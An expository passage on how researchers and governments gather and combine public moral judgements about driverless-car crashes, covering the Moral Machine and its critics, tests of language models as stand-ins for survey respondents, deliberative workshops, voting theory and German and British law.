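Awad and colleagues needed data on that scale because they wanted to test nine features of a crash together and also compare countries. A typical survey tests two or three. Recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and they thought that testing nine features in each would be nearly impossible. So they let anyone take part and hoped the site would spread.

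This gave the researchers a self-selected sample of people who had heard of the site, had internet access and felt like playing. They say the sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy public that will buy driverless cars first, but likely buyers are a poor substitute for pedestrians. The researchers also warn policymakers not to treat the sample's answers as the final word.

About a fifth of the participants (492,921) also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these made much difference to the answers, and none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both leaned towards sparing women, though women did so more strongly. This is somewhat reassuring, because having too many young men in the sample barely distorts the results if young men answer like everyone else. But the comparison covers only people who came to the site and agreed to fill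 in a form, and people unwilling to play a game about killing pedestrians might answer differently.

### What to show them

In one of the dilemmas, a car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Participants click on the outcome they prefer.

Her click alone is weak evidence of her motives. She may have saved the passengers because one of them is a child, because the pedestrians were breaking the law, because she thinks a car should protect its passengers, or because she would rather it didn't swerve. The researchers separated these motives by varying the features at random. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and there were two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. In every dilemma, the researchers also randomised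 which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

To measure the effect of age, the researchers compared how often participants spared younger and older characters when a dilemma set one against the other. Everything else varied at random, so the other features tended to balance out. The difference between these two rates is called the average marginal component effect. A value of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and 1 would mean that participants always spared the young. The effect was 0.49. Since each choice spared one group and killed the other, this means participants spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

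An average like this doesn't show how the preference is spread among people, which a legislator would want to know. The same average could result if nearly everyone spared the young in three dilemmas out of four, or if three quarters of people always did and the rest never did.

The table gives the direction and rough strength of all nine preferences.

| Feature | Worldwide preference | Variation between countries |
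|---|---|---|
| Species | Strong, for humans over pets | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Number of lives | Strong, for saving more | Stronger in individualistic cultures |
| Age | Strong, for the young | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, much stronger in the Southern |
| Obeying the law | Moderate, for those crossing legally | Similar in all clusters, but stronger in richer countries with stronger institutions |
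| Social status | Clear but weaker, for higher status | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, much stronger in the Southern |
| Fitness | Weak, for the fit | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Gender | Weak, for women | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Place | Weak, for pedestrians over passengers | Similar in all clusters |
| Action | Weak, for staying on course | Differs between clusters |

The researchers calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then used a statistical program to group countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The clusters roughly match an existing map of world cultures, which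 is more persuasive than their existence alone because a clustering program will find groups in almost any data. They also reappear among participants who used only the pictures and not the written descriptions, so translation is an unlikely cause.

Some national differences correlate with social conditions. In countries with greater economic inequality, participants favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a carmaker that programmed its cars to follow local preferences would add to the inequality that produced them.

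Awad and his co-authors regard the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, but not as instructions. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ethics commission's view that cars must not distinguish people by age. The researchers don't ask governments to follow the public on this, but they predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, and think officials should have an explanation ready.

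The dilemmas also left out uncertainty and family ties. Every death was certain, as in the trolley cases, and the car never made errors such as mistaking a child for a short adult. None of the characters was related to the participant. The researchers made these simplifications to keep the project manageable, but engineers can't use the results to learn how people would compare a 2% risk to a cyclist with a 1% risk to a passenger.

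### Which answers to allow

The Moral Machine did not let players answer that the car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission caused the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly matched to each population, about one feature at a time. Some participants could only choose which group the car should kill, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

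Both figures can be true. Someone who only very slightly prefers saving women still has to choose them when she has no other way to answer, so the 87.7% shows how many people have that preference but not how strong it is. In the Moral Machine, where gender competed with eight other features, the preference for women was weak.

Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Bigman and Gray add that if the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

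In a reply that *Nature* published with the criticism, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They also pointed out that a participant who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it herself and decided on the other features. It is true that if millions had done so, there would have been no age effect, but that is a lot to expect of people clicking through a game.

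Bigman and Gray had already tried a different wording in a second study, with 843 Americans. The third option now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support was still 92.6% for ignoring gender, 88.8% for ignoring fitness and 84.7% for ignoring status. But on half of the questions, support for the equality answer was at least 16 percentage points lower than in the first study, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Some of the drop may be due to the participants, who came from Mechanical Turk this time and not from a matched sample. The wording probably matters too, but the results still don't support the idea that people want cars to select by gender.

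Age is harder to settle. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine players could adjust a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status. For status, this contradicted their earlier choices, which had favoured the rich. On age, they still favoured the young. The slider questions didn't use the word "kill", but each slider started near the player's estimated preference, and people often leave a slider close to where they find it. Awad and his co-authors partly addressed this by separately analysing the sliders people had moved, and the results were similar.

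In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features such as the number of people to one that also considered age, gender and status. This doesn't settle the question of age either, because respondents couldn't choose a car that considered age without gender and status, so someone who wanted to give priority to children but not to the rich had to reject the second car.

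A forced choice also hides indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments in which people decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. When people could flip a coin instead, some did so in most of the scenarios, not just in a few close ones. Their reasons matter to anyone writing a formula, because a lottery would respect the view of someone who thinks both patients deserve the kidney equally, but if she needs to know more about them, the formula may be missing a factor.

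### The same question on another day

Surveys normally ask each question once, on the assumption that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking the same people the same questions about kidney cases in repeated sessions. Some people changed their answers although nothing about the patients had changed, most often in controversial cases, where each patient had a claim that the other lacked.

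Suppose each person in a survey has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, because of mood or inattention. If asked the same question twice, a person will contradict herself in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. If 70% of people favour patient A, the survey will show 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. Random slips thus make a majority look smaller, but they don't reverse it.

Unreliable answers do more damage when someone tries to learn one person's values from a few dozen answers, as researchers have done to set weights for kidney exchange. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines software that chooses each question based on the previous answers, so that it needs to ask fewer. How well this works depends on the assumptions built into the software about people's moral preferences, and on how much their answers vary. An early mistaken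 answer could presumably lead the software to choose the wrong questions later.

The calculation also assumes that people have settled views. Some people may not have a settled view on whether a long wait should count for more than a drinking habit, and may work out an answer each time someone asks. Repeating the question won't help them much, but giving them time to think might.

### Asking a language model instead

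Collecting people's answers is slow and expensive, so researchers may want language models to predict them. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 14 choices about which patient should get a kidney. People had already made the same choices. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers ran each model through the whole set 60 times.

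When patients differed in only one feature, the models mostly agreed with people, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less on dependants, where people tended to favour the patient with more but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. The models and people differed more when features conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people generally put age ahead of drinking but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health problem. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

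The models' answers also varied far less than people's. In the 14 choices, 17.3% of the human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of the models' answers. Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare the spread of a crowd's answers with that of a single model's, because an institution would probably use one model over and over. On cases from Boerstler and colleagues, the models agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but often took the minority side in controversial cases.

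The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, but still much less often than people did. When the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models still almost always picked a patient.

Training on human decisions improved the models' predictions. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. The best of these, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of the decisions correctly, up from 58% before training. But a decision tree, a much simpler program that splits cases by one feature at a time, did slightly better at 78%. The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where people had made a choice, and they did not flip a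 coin in more than three quarters of the cases where people had flipped one.

On this evidence, model answers can't replace human ones. The nine models are now old, and newer ones may have lost some of these quirks. But even a model that predicted the majority's answers perfectly would leave out the views of the minority, who may be the people a rule endangers. Researchers would also need human answers to check the model's predictions, particularly in the controversial cases where predictions would be most useful.

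Someone who surveys a model may get back the preferences that its trainer put in. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the car dilemmas and found that it consistently favoured others over itself, even when the personal stakes were high, whereas the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed wanted a car that protected them. Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of the model, one to be self-interested and one to follow a Kantian rule. When family members were at risk, the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car that minimises deaths, but the Kantian version didn't change its answer. A model can still help to test a questionnaire for confusing wording before people see it.

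### Letting people learn and argue first

A poll records what people think when they are asked. In deliberative research, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains, participants have time to learn about a subject, hear other views and discuss trade-offs before they form an opinion. The British government used this approach to prepare its draft safety principles for automated vehicles. By law, these vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government wanted to know what the public took that to mean.

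The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people. The researchers held two in Leicester, two in Stirling and two for residents of Acle and other villages in Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Participants talked about their experience of the roads, watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. They then sorted scenario cards, worked through a journey to hospital, and discussed what evidence would convince them that a vehicle was safe. They completed surveys before and after the workshops.

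The participants, who did not have to decide whom a car should kill, mostly described good driving as behaviour, such as leaving space, anticipating hazards, staying calm and being considerate. They didn't naturally think of it in terms of casualty rates. Rural drivers wanted a car that could recognise horses and manage blind bends, and some feared that a car that rigidly followed every rule would provoke other drivers to do something dangerous. Several groups asked for "common sense" or "intuition", which are much harder to turn into software.

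Separating drivers from non-drivers was useful. Most drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described frequent crashes and impatient drivers. Combining the two groups in a poll could have produced a reassuring average that hid the views of the people who feel least safe.

Participants wanted the government to set the standard, and they didn't trust manufacturers to assess themselves. When asked afterwards which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety data. Many found the phrase "careful and competent" vague, but the share who thought it a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, while the share who said no fell only from 17.2% to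 10.7%.

The researchers showed participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. But the Department for Transport describes the benchmark as the test the law uses to judge whether a human is driving safely, which sounds like something an ordinary driver should pass. If regulators set the standard near the average, they can't claim the support of the 72.6%, who endorsed a stricter one.

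The participants' change of mind differs from the instability in the kidney surveys because they had new information and had heard each other's reasons. Workshops are meant to help people reconsider, but the organisers choose the video, the expert and the graph, and surveys before and after can't show whether participants learned or were persuaded. A comparison group can at least show whether opinion was changing anyway. The UK government's *Great self driving exploration* combined three weeks of workshops with two rounds of polling among local residents who hadn't taken part. It also included a national survey of 4,027 people in areas the research hadn't reached.

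More time may also help. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* brought together over 150 people in five places in 2018. Each attended three workshops over several weeks, which gave them time to think between sessions and to talk to people outside the workshops.

Workshops with 84 people can't show what share of the country holds a view, as the Department for Transport's researchers acknowledge. A poll can, but it counts only the answers its designer thought of. It seems sensible to hold workshops first, to find out which options and reasons people care about, and then put those options to a representative sample. The researchers recommend a survey of this kind as the next step.

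### Warning signs

Anyone who receives the results of such an exercise can check for several problems before relying on them.

- People who bear the risk are missing. For a car, look for non-drivers, cyclists and the very old. The Norfolk workshop for non-drivers had only 11 people, partly because the journey to the venue put others off.
- There was no way to answer "treat them equally", "I can't decide" or "no machine should do this".
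- The result changes when someone rewords the question. Giving each half of the sample a different wording is a cheap test, and a preference that survives only one of them shouldn't become a rule.
- A large percentage is presented as a strong feeling. Ask what people would give up for the preference, such as how many extra deaths they would accept.
- Nobody answered twice. Repeating a few questions a week later would show how much of a narrow majority might be noise.
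- Many answers were thrown out. In their first study, Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of about 3,000 people for failing attention checks, under rules they had published beforehand. Without such rules, a researcher could drop inconvenient answers.
- Every outcome in the scenarios was certain.
- The organisation that wants a particular answer also wrote the briefing material.
- Some of the "respondents" were language models.

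## Combining judgements that conflict

Even if a survey has none of these faults, the people who answer it will disagree, and someone has to combine their answers into one rule for the car. This is called aggregation, and two reasonable ways of doing it can produce different rules from the same answers.

### Why people keep disagreeing

Some disagreements are about facts. Two people may both want as few serious injuries as possible but disagree about whether giving cyclists more room causes head-on collisions, which crash data could settle. Crash data couldn't settle a disagreement about principle, such as whether a car should save the larger number or whether nobody may be sacrificed for others. People who share principles may also rank them differently. Most people want cars to protect children and to treat everyone equally, but they have to decide which matters more when a car can protect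 either a child or a pensioner. The Moral Machine's country clusters suggest that their answer depends partly on where they live.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that this kind of disagreement is normal among reasonable people in a free society. The evidence on moral questions is complex, people give the same considerations different weight, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and each person's judgement reflects the life she has led. He called these the burdens of judgement. If he is right, more information and better discussion will narrow the disagreement about cars but won't end it, even if nobody is selfish or stupid.

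Consensus, meaning agreement to which no participant objects, is therefore too much to expect from a large public. Requiring it also gives every participant a veto, as it does for each state in talks on autonomous weapons. Most procedures require less agreement than this.

### A majority that goes in a circle

Letting the majority decide works well enough when there are two options, but it can fail to produce an answer when there are three. Suppose the public is considering three rules for a car that can't avoid a crash. Rule X minimises deaths, rule Y gives priority to people outside the car, and rule Z makes the car brake in its lane whatever happens.

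| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | X | Y | Z |
| 33% | Y | Z | X |
| 32% | Z | X | Y |

The first and last groups prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by 67 to 33. Y beats Z by 68 to 32, but Z beats X by 65 to 35. Whichever rule the legislature adopts, about two thirds of voters would prefer one of the others. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when we add the rankings together. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle.

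A legislature could vote on two of the rules first and then vote between the winner and the third. If it starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, the final winner is X, and if it starts with Z and X, the final winner is Y. So whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the rule, and can truthfully say that a large majority supported it in the final vote.

### Arrow's theorem

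In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure based on rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions when there are three or more options. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) treat unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the absence of a dictator as axioms, and include two more conditions in their definition of a voting rule. The table lists all five conditions and what a designer gains by dropping each one.

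| Condition | What it requires | What dropping it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Any rankings | The procedure works whatever rankings people hold | Majority voting, if people's rankings follow a suitable pattern |
| A collective ranking | The result puts all the options in one order | A set of joint winners, or a lottery |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the result | A ranking fixed beforehand, whatever people answer |
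| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B | Points systems |
| No dictator | Nobody's ranking prevails in every case | One person decides, perhaps someone drawn by lot |

The first condition is easiest to drop when the question concerns a single quantity. Suppose people are choosing whether a car should leave a cyclist 1, 1.5 or 2 metres of room. If each person has a favourite distance and likes the others less the further they are from it, nobody ranks 1.5 metres last, so majority voting can't produce a cycle. In the example above, by contrast, every rule is some group's last choice. Asking the public about one quantity at a time therefore helps where possible, although a choice among X, Y and Z can't be reduced to a single quantity.

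Dropping independence allows points systems, the best known of which is the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice and 1 to her second. For every 100 voters in the example, X gets 35 × 2 + 32 × 1 = 102 points, Y gets 101 and Z gets 97, so X wins and Z comes last. But without Y, Z beats X by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed her mind about X or Z.

There is a case for letting the order of X and Z depend on the options ranked between them. A voter who puts another option between X and Z may feel more strongly about the difference than one who ranks them next to each other. According to Sana and colleagues, the economist Eric Maskin has shown that if the order of two options may also depend on how many others people rank between them, only the Borda count meets the weakened conditions. Sana and colleagues also tested five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish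 local elections, measuring how much the results would change if one candidate dropped out and how far the results respected majority preferences. The Borda count did best on both measures. Arrow's theorem shows that every procedure fails in some possible case, but a regulator might reasonably accept one that fails rarely and mildly. Council elections are only indirect evidence of how often the Borda count would fail on questions about crashes.

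Adding a near-copy of a losing option can also change the winner of a Borda count, which matters for machines because engineers decide which options to list. Suppose 60% of people want a car to brake and 40% want it to swerve. An engineer then adds a second, slightly worse swerve. The 60% rank the options as brake, swerve, second swerve, and the 40% rank them as swerve, second swerve, brake. Braking now gets 120 points for every 100 voters and the first swerve gets 140, so the car swerves. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent theory, describes the same problem in the training of language models. Developers often train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and under ideal conditions the standard method ranks the answers as a Borda count would. Many near-copies of one answer can then change the scores of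 the rest.

Halpern and colleagues also discuss maximal lotteries, which don't require a collective ranking. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats every other, it gets all the probability. For the three rules above, the lottery gives 36% to X, 30% to Y and 34% to Z. These probabilities reflect the real conflict in the cycle without declaring a winner. But a legislature that chose its crash rule by lottery would have trouble defending the result to a bereaved family, even though some people in the kidney experiments preferred a coin flip to choosing a patient.

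### A voting system for cars

Several of the Moral Machine's creators helped design a system that would use the answers it collected to decide what a car does. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into four steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** They used 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
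2. **Model each voter.** They describe each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types of character, and how many there are in total. Each voter gets a weight for every number. Multiplying the numbers by her weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's score.
3. **Average the models.** They take the mean of all 1.3 million sets of weights, which produces a single set.
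4. **Decide at runtime.** When a car faces a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The second step allows for inconsistent answers. If one outcome scores 1 point higher than another for a voter, the model gives her an 84% chance of choosing it. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The researchers then find the weights that make her actual answers most likely. They average the models in advance because a car has only a fraction of a second to decide and can't run 1.3 million of them. The fourth step applies only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

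Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the fourth step amounts to a vote. They consider voting rules, such as the Borda count, that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and never count extra support against an option. When any of these rules is applied to the population that the average model describes, the highest-scoring option always wins or ties for first place. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to further voting rules and kinds of model. They suggest that a designer could justify what the machine does by citing the good properties of all these rules.

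I think this reading of the theorem is too generous, because the voting rules agree only after averaging has removed the conflict. The average model describes a population whose preferences scatter around one set of weights, so a majority cycle can't occur in it. If each of the three groups above gives 2 to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, the average scores for X, Y and Z are 1.02, 1.01 and 0.97. The car then follows rule X every time, and the average weights don't show that 65% of voters prefer Z to X.

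Noothigattu and colleagues measured the average model's accuracy by how often it picked the outcome that would win a Borda count among the individual voter models. In tests on 3,000 made-up dilemmas, it did so in 98.2% of those with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little compared with consulting all the models, but they don't measure how well the models match what people think. The researchers say they couldn't test that because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would collectively choose.

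The individual models may be unreliable, since each estimates 23 weights from only 14 answers. In simulations with artificial voters whose true weights the researchers knew, models based on 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and models based on 100 comparisons did so 92.4% of the time. Later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights have something in common. A related project to decide where a Pittsburgh charity sends donated food asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff rather than the online public. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

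Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in the average. That is plausible for random slips, but not for errors that everyone shares. Critics of the Moral Machine pointed out that the website forced people to choose between men and women. If so, the average weights will include a preference about gender that many voters would disown. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using gender and profession at all is contentious. A regulator could delete the contentious features before averaging, but then the regulator, not the voters, would have made the decision.

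Modelling each voter separately has advantages over pooling everyone's answers. If every voter's model prefers one outcome to another, so does the average. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when developers instead fit one simple set of weights to a group's pooled answers, those weights can rank an option below one that everyone likes less. Separate models also preserve differences of opinion until they are averaged. When each person answers only one question and the answers are pooled, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one that is bitterly split in half. Two answers from each person can be enough to tell the two populations apart, under fairly mild conditions.

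### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagined a majority and a minority, with the members of each group sharing the same preferences, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. A minority with 30% of the population might expect to win 30% of these cases, but it wins fewer when everyone's preferences are averaged.

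Suppose 70% of people care only about feature 1, say the number of deaths, and 30% care only about feature 2, say whether the victims were obeying the law. The average weights are then 0.7 and 0.3. Let the two options in each dilemma differ on each feature by an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely and the two features independent. In a contested case, feature 1 favours one option and feature 2 favours the other. The minority wins only if

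0.3 × (difference in feature 2) > 0.7 × (difference in feature 1),

which means that the difference in feature 1 must be less than 3/7 of the difference in feature 2. The difference in feature 2 averages 1/2, so the chance of this is 3/7 × 1/2 = 3/14, or about 21%.

The exact number depends on how the options vary. Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, and under their formula the same minority wins about 26% of contested cases. Its share falls further as the groups' values become more opposed, which they measure by the angle between the two sets of weights. The angle is 90 degrees when the groups care about unrelated things, as here, and 180 degrees when each wants exactly what the other rejects. At 150 degrees, the same 30% of the population would win only about 13%.

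Averaging has a fair defence in the first example. The minority does better than it would under ordinary majority rule, where people would vote separately on each dilemma and the 70% would win every time. The minority also wins the cases it cares about most, which are those with a large difference in feature 2. If we add up the differences in feature 2 over all contested cases, the minority wins about 29% of the total, very close to its share of the population. This defence is weaker when the two groups' values are nearly opposite, because both groups then tend to feel strongly about the same cases.

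In the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, someone who answers very consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, so she has more influence on the average. It is hard to see why a person who finds these questions difficult should have less say. Feffer and colleagues avoid this by giving every voter's weights the same overall size.

### When people answer to win

So far everyone has answered honestly. But if the answers control real cars, people have a reason to exaggerate. In the example, the minority honestly reports weights of 0 on deaths and 1 on legality. The majority is indifferent to legality, but it could claim to oppose any weight on it, and report 0.90 on deaths and −0.43 on legality. The averages become

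- deaths: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63
- legality: 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 = 0

and the minority's view disappears. Only the ratio of the weights affects the car's choices, so the majority now wins every contested case.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. So in any stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority gets its way. If the groups are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in their values, there is no stable outcome, and each has a reason to keep changing its answers in response to the other. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group needn't conspire, as long as each knows the size of the groups and which way the average is leaning.

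Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to misstate their views to influence the result, since their answers didn't control anything. A motoring organisation would have a reason if it learned that next year's software depended on a public questionnaire. Whoever runs such an exercise should assume that the first round of answers will be more honest than the second.

Replacing the mean with a median makes lying less useful but doesn't help the minority. If 70% of people report the same weights and the designer takes the median of each weight separately, the result is the majority's weights. The majority then wins every contested case, even when everyone is honest.

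Drawing one person at random and following her view solves both problems. The minority wins 30% of contested cases on average, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's answers count only if she is drawn, in which case honest answers serve her best. Theorists call this random dictatorship and have generally disliked it, since it leaves an important decision to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that it can also do badly when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else has a slight preference the other way. For example, if wheelchair users badly need cars to wait longer at crossings and most drivers would mildly prefer not to wait, a random draw would nearly always pick a driver.

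Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how serious this is on data from four areas, including the Moral Machine and kidney allocation, and found that random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit. They also found that people in the Moral Machine data disagree about which way to decide, whereas people choosing between kidney patients mostly agree on the direction and differ in how strongly they feel. If that holds more widely, a committee writing a kidney formula has an easier job than one writing a rule for cars, because averaging strong and weak preferences for the same thing gives a compromise that both sides can recognise.

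### Limits on what a majority can do

Another approach is to require a supermajority, so that a new policy replaces the existing one only if more than, say, two thirds of voters prefer it. In the cycle above, X still beats Y with 67% and Y still beats Z with 68%, but Z's 65% is no longer enough to replace X, so the voting can stop at X. A two-thirds threshold prevents any cycle among three options, because each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle. The three percentages therefore can't add up to more than 200, and they can't all exceed two thirds. With four options, a new policy has to win more than three quarters of the vote.

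However, a supermajority requirement keeps the existing policy in place unless a great many people reject it. At a threshold of 70%, no rule in the example can replace any other, so the car keeps the rule it started with, which an engineer probably chose before anyone voted. A supermajority therefore makes most sense for changes that would put someone in more danger, where a bias towards keeping the existing policy is a reasonable protection.

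A designer can also protect minorities directly by setting a floor, a minimum benefit that everyone must receive. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for the policy with the greatest total benefit that meets this condition, which they do by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested the idea on 2,387 people's preferences about language models' answers. Without a floor, some people did worse than if the system had chosen at random. Setting a floor kept everyone at or above the minimum but lowered the average benefit, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to satisfy without greatly reducing the benefit to others.

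For life-and-death choices, a floor that limits risk seems much easier to defend than one based on preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how well a policy fits each person's preferences, so a man who wants cars to spare the rich would also be entitled to his minimum, which few people would want to grant him. A floor that limits risk could require that no group of road users face a greater chance of death from automated cars than it faces from human drivers today. It would protect cyclists whether or not they answered the survey, and whatever their views on whom cars should spare.

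The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different kind of protection, the moral parliament, for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain before they vote. For a public that disagrees, each moral view could get seats in proportion to its number of supporters. Delegates who care most about cyclists might then give up their demands on motorway driving in return for more room on city streets. Averaging the weights would produce this trade only by chance.

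A delegation with 70% of the seats has no obvious need to trade, since it can win every vote. Bostrom proposed that delegates bargain as though each option's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, which gives even a small delegation something to offer. This has the fairness of a random draw without drawing lots. But somebody still has to decide which views get seats and what happens if the bargaining fails. A real parliament of this kind might also be slow, which matters less for a rule that engineers write months in advance than for a decision during a crash.

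### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

All these procedures assume that people must compare whole sets of values, but the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that they often don't need to. People can agree to protect endangered species even if some care about the animals themselves, some about future medicines and some about God's creation. Judges can agree on who wins a case without sharing a theory of law. Sunstein thought diverse societies usually manage to have law at all through such agreements, and that people can show each other respect by keeping quiet about their deep reasons.

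People with different values can accept a rule that a car must not select people by age. A Kantian accepts it because people have equal dignity, a utilitarian because sensors can't judge age reliably and older people would be afraid to go out if cars selected by age, and a carmaker's lawyer because she doesn't want to defend such selection to a jury. A committee can therefore adopt the rule while its members disagree about the reasons, as Germany's ethics commission did on some points.

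A committee looking for such agreements would ask people which specific rules they could accept before asking about their principles. It would probably find more agreement on prohibitions than on commands, since people who hold different moral theories agree more often that an act is wrong than on what should be done instead.

This kind of agreement can break down when a new case arises. Suppose an engineer wants the car to leave more room for children because they are more likely to run into the road. The utilitarian will approve, and the Kantian may too, if the car is responding to how children behave and not to what their lives are worth. The lawyer may object to any software that distinguishes people by age. They all agreed on the wording of the rule, but it doesn't make clear whether this counts as selecting people by age. Someone with the authority to interpret the rule will have to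 decide, and will need reasons that the committee never supplied.

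## Setting limits and standards in law

A legislature often has to act before the public, or even its own advisers, agree. Germany and Britain dealt with disagreement differently in their laws on driverless cars, passed in 2021 and 2024 respectively. The German law lists considerations that a car's software may not act on when it can't avoid hurting someone. The British law hardly mentions such crashes. It requires the vehicle to drive as safely as a careful and competent human, and makes a minister decide whether it does.

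### The German commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its members included lawyers and philosophers. Four of the rules the commission published in 2017 directly concern who gets hurt.

- Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of every other utilitarian consideration.
- Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property when a car can't avoid a hazard.
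- Rule 8 warns that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

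Few people would object to rule 7, under which a car should hit a parked van rather than a cyclist. Rule 9 is harder to apply, because software that reduces injuries in general will sometimes have to treat a crash with one victim as better than a crash with three, which looks a lot like offsetting.

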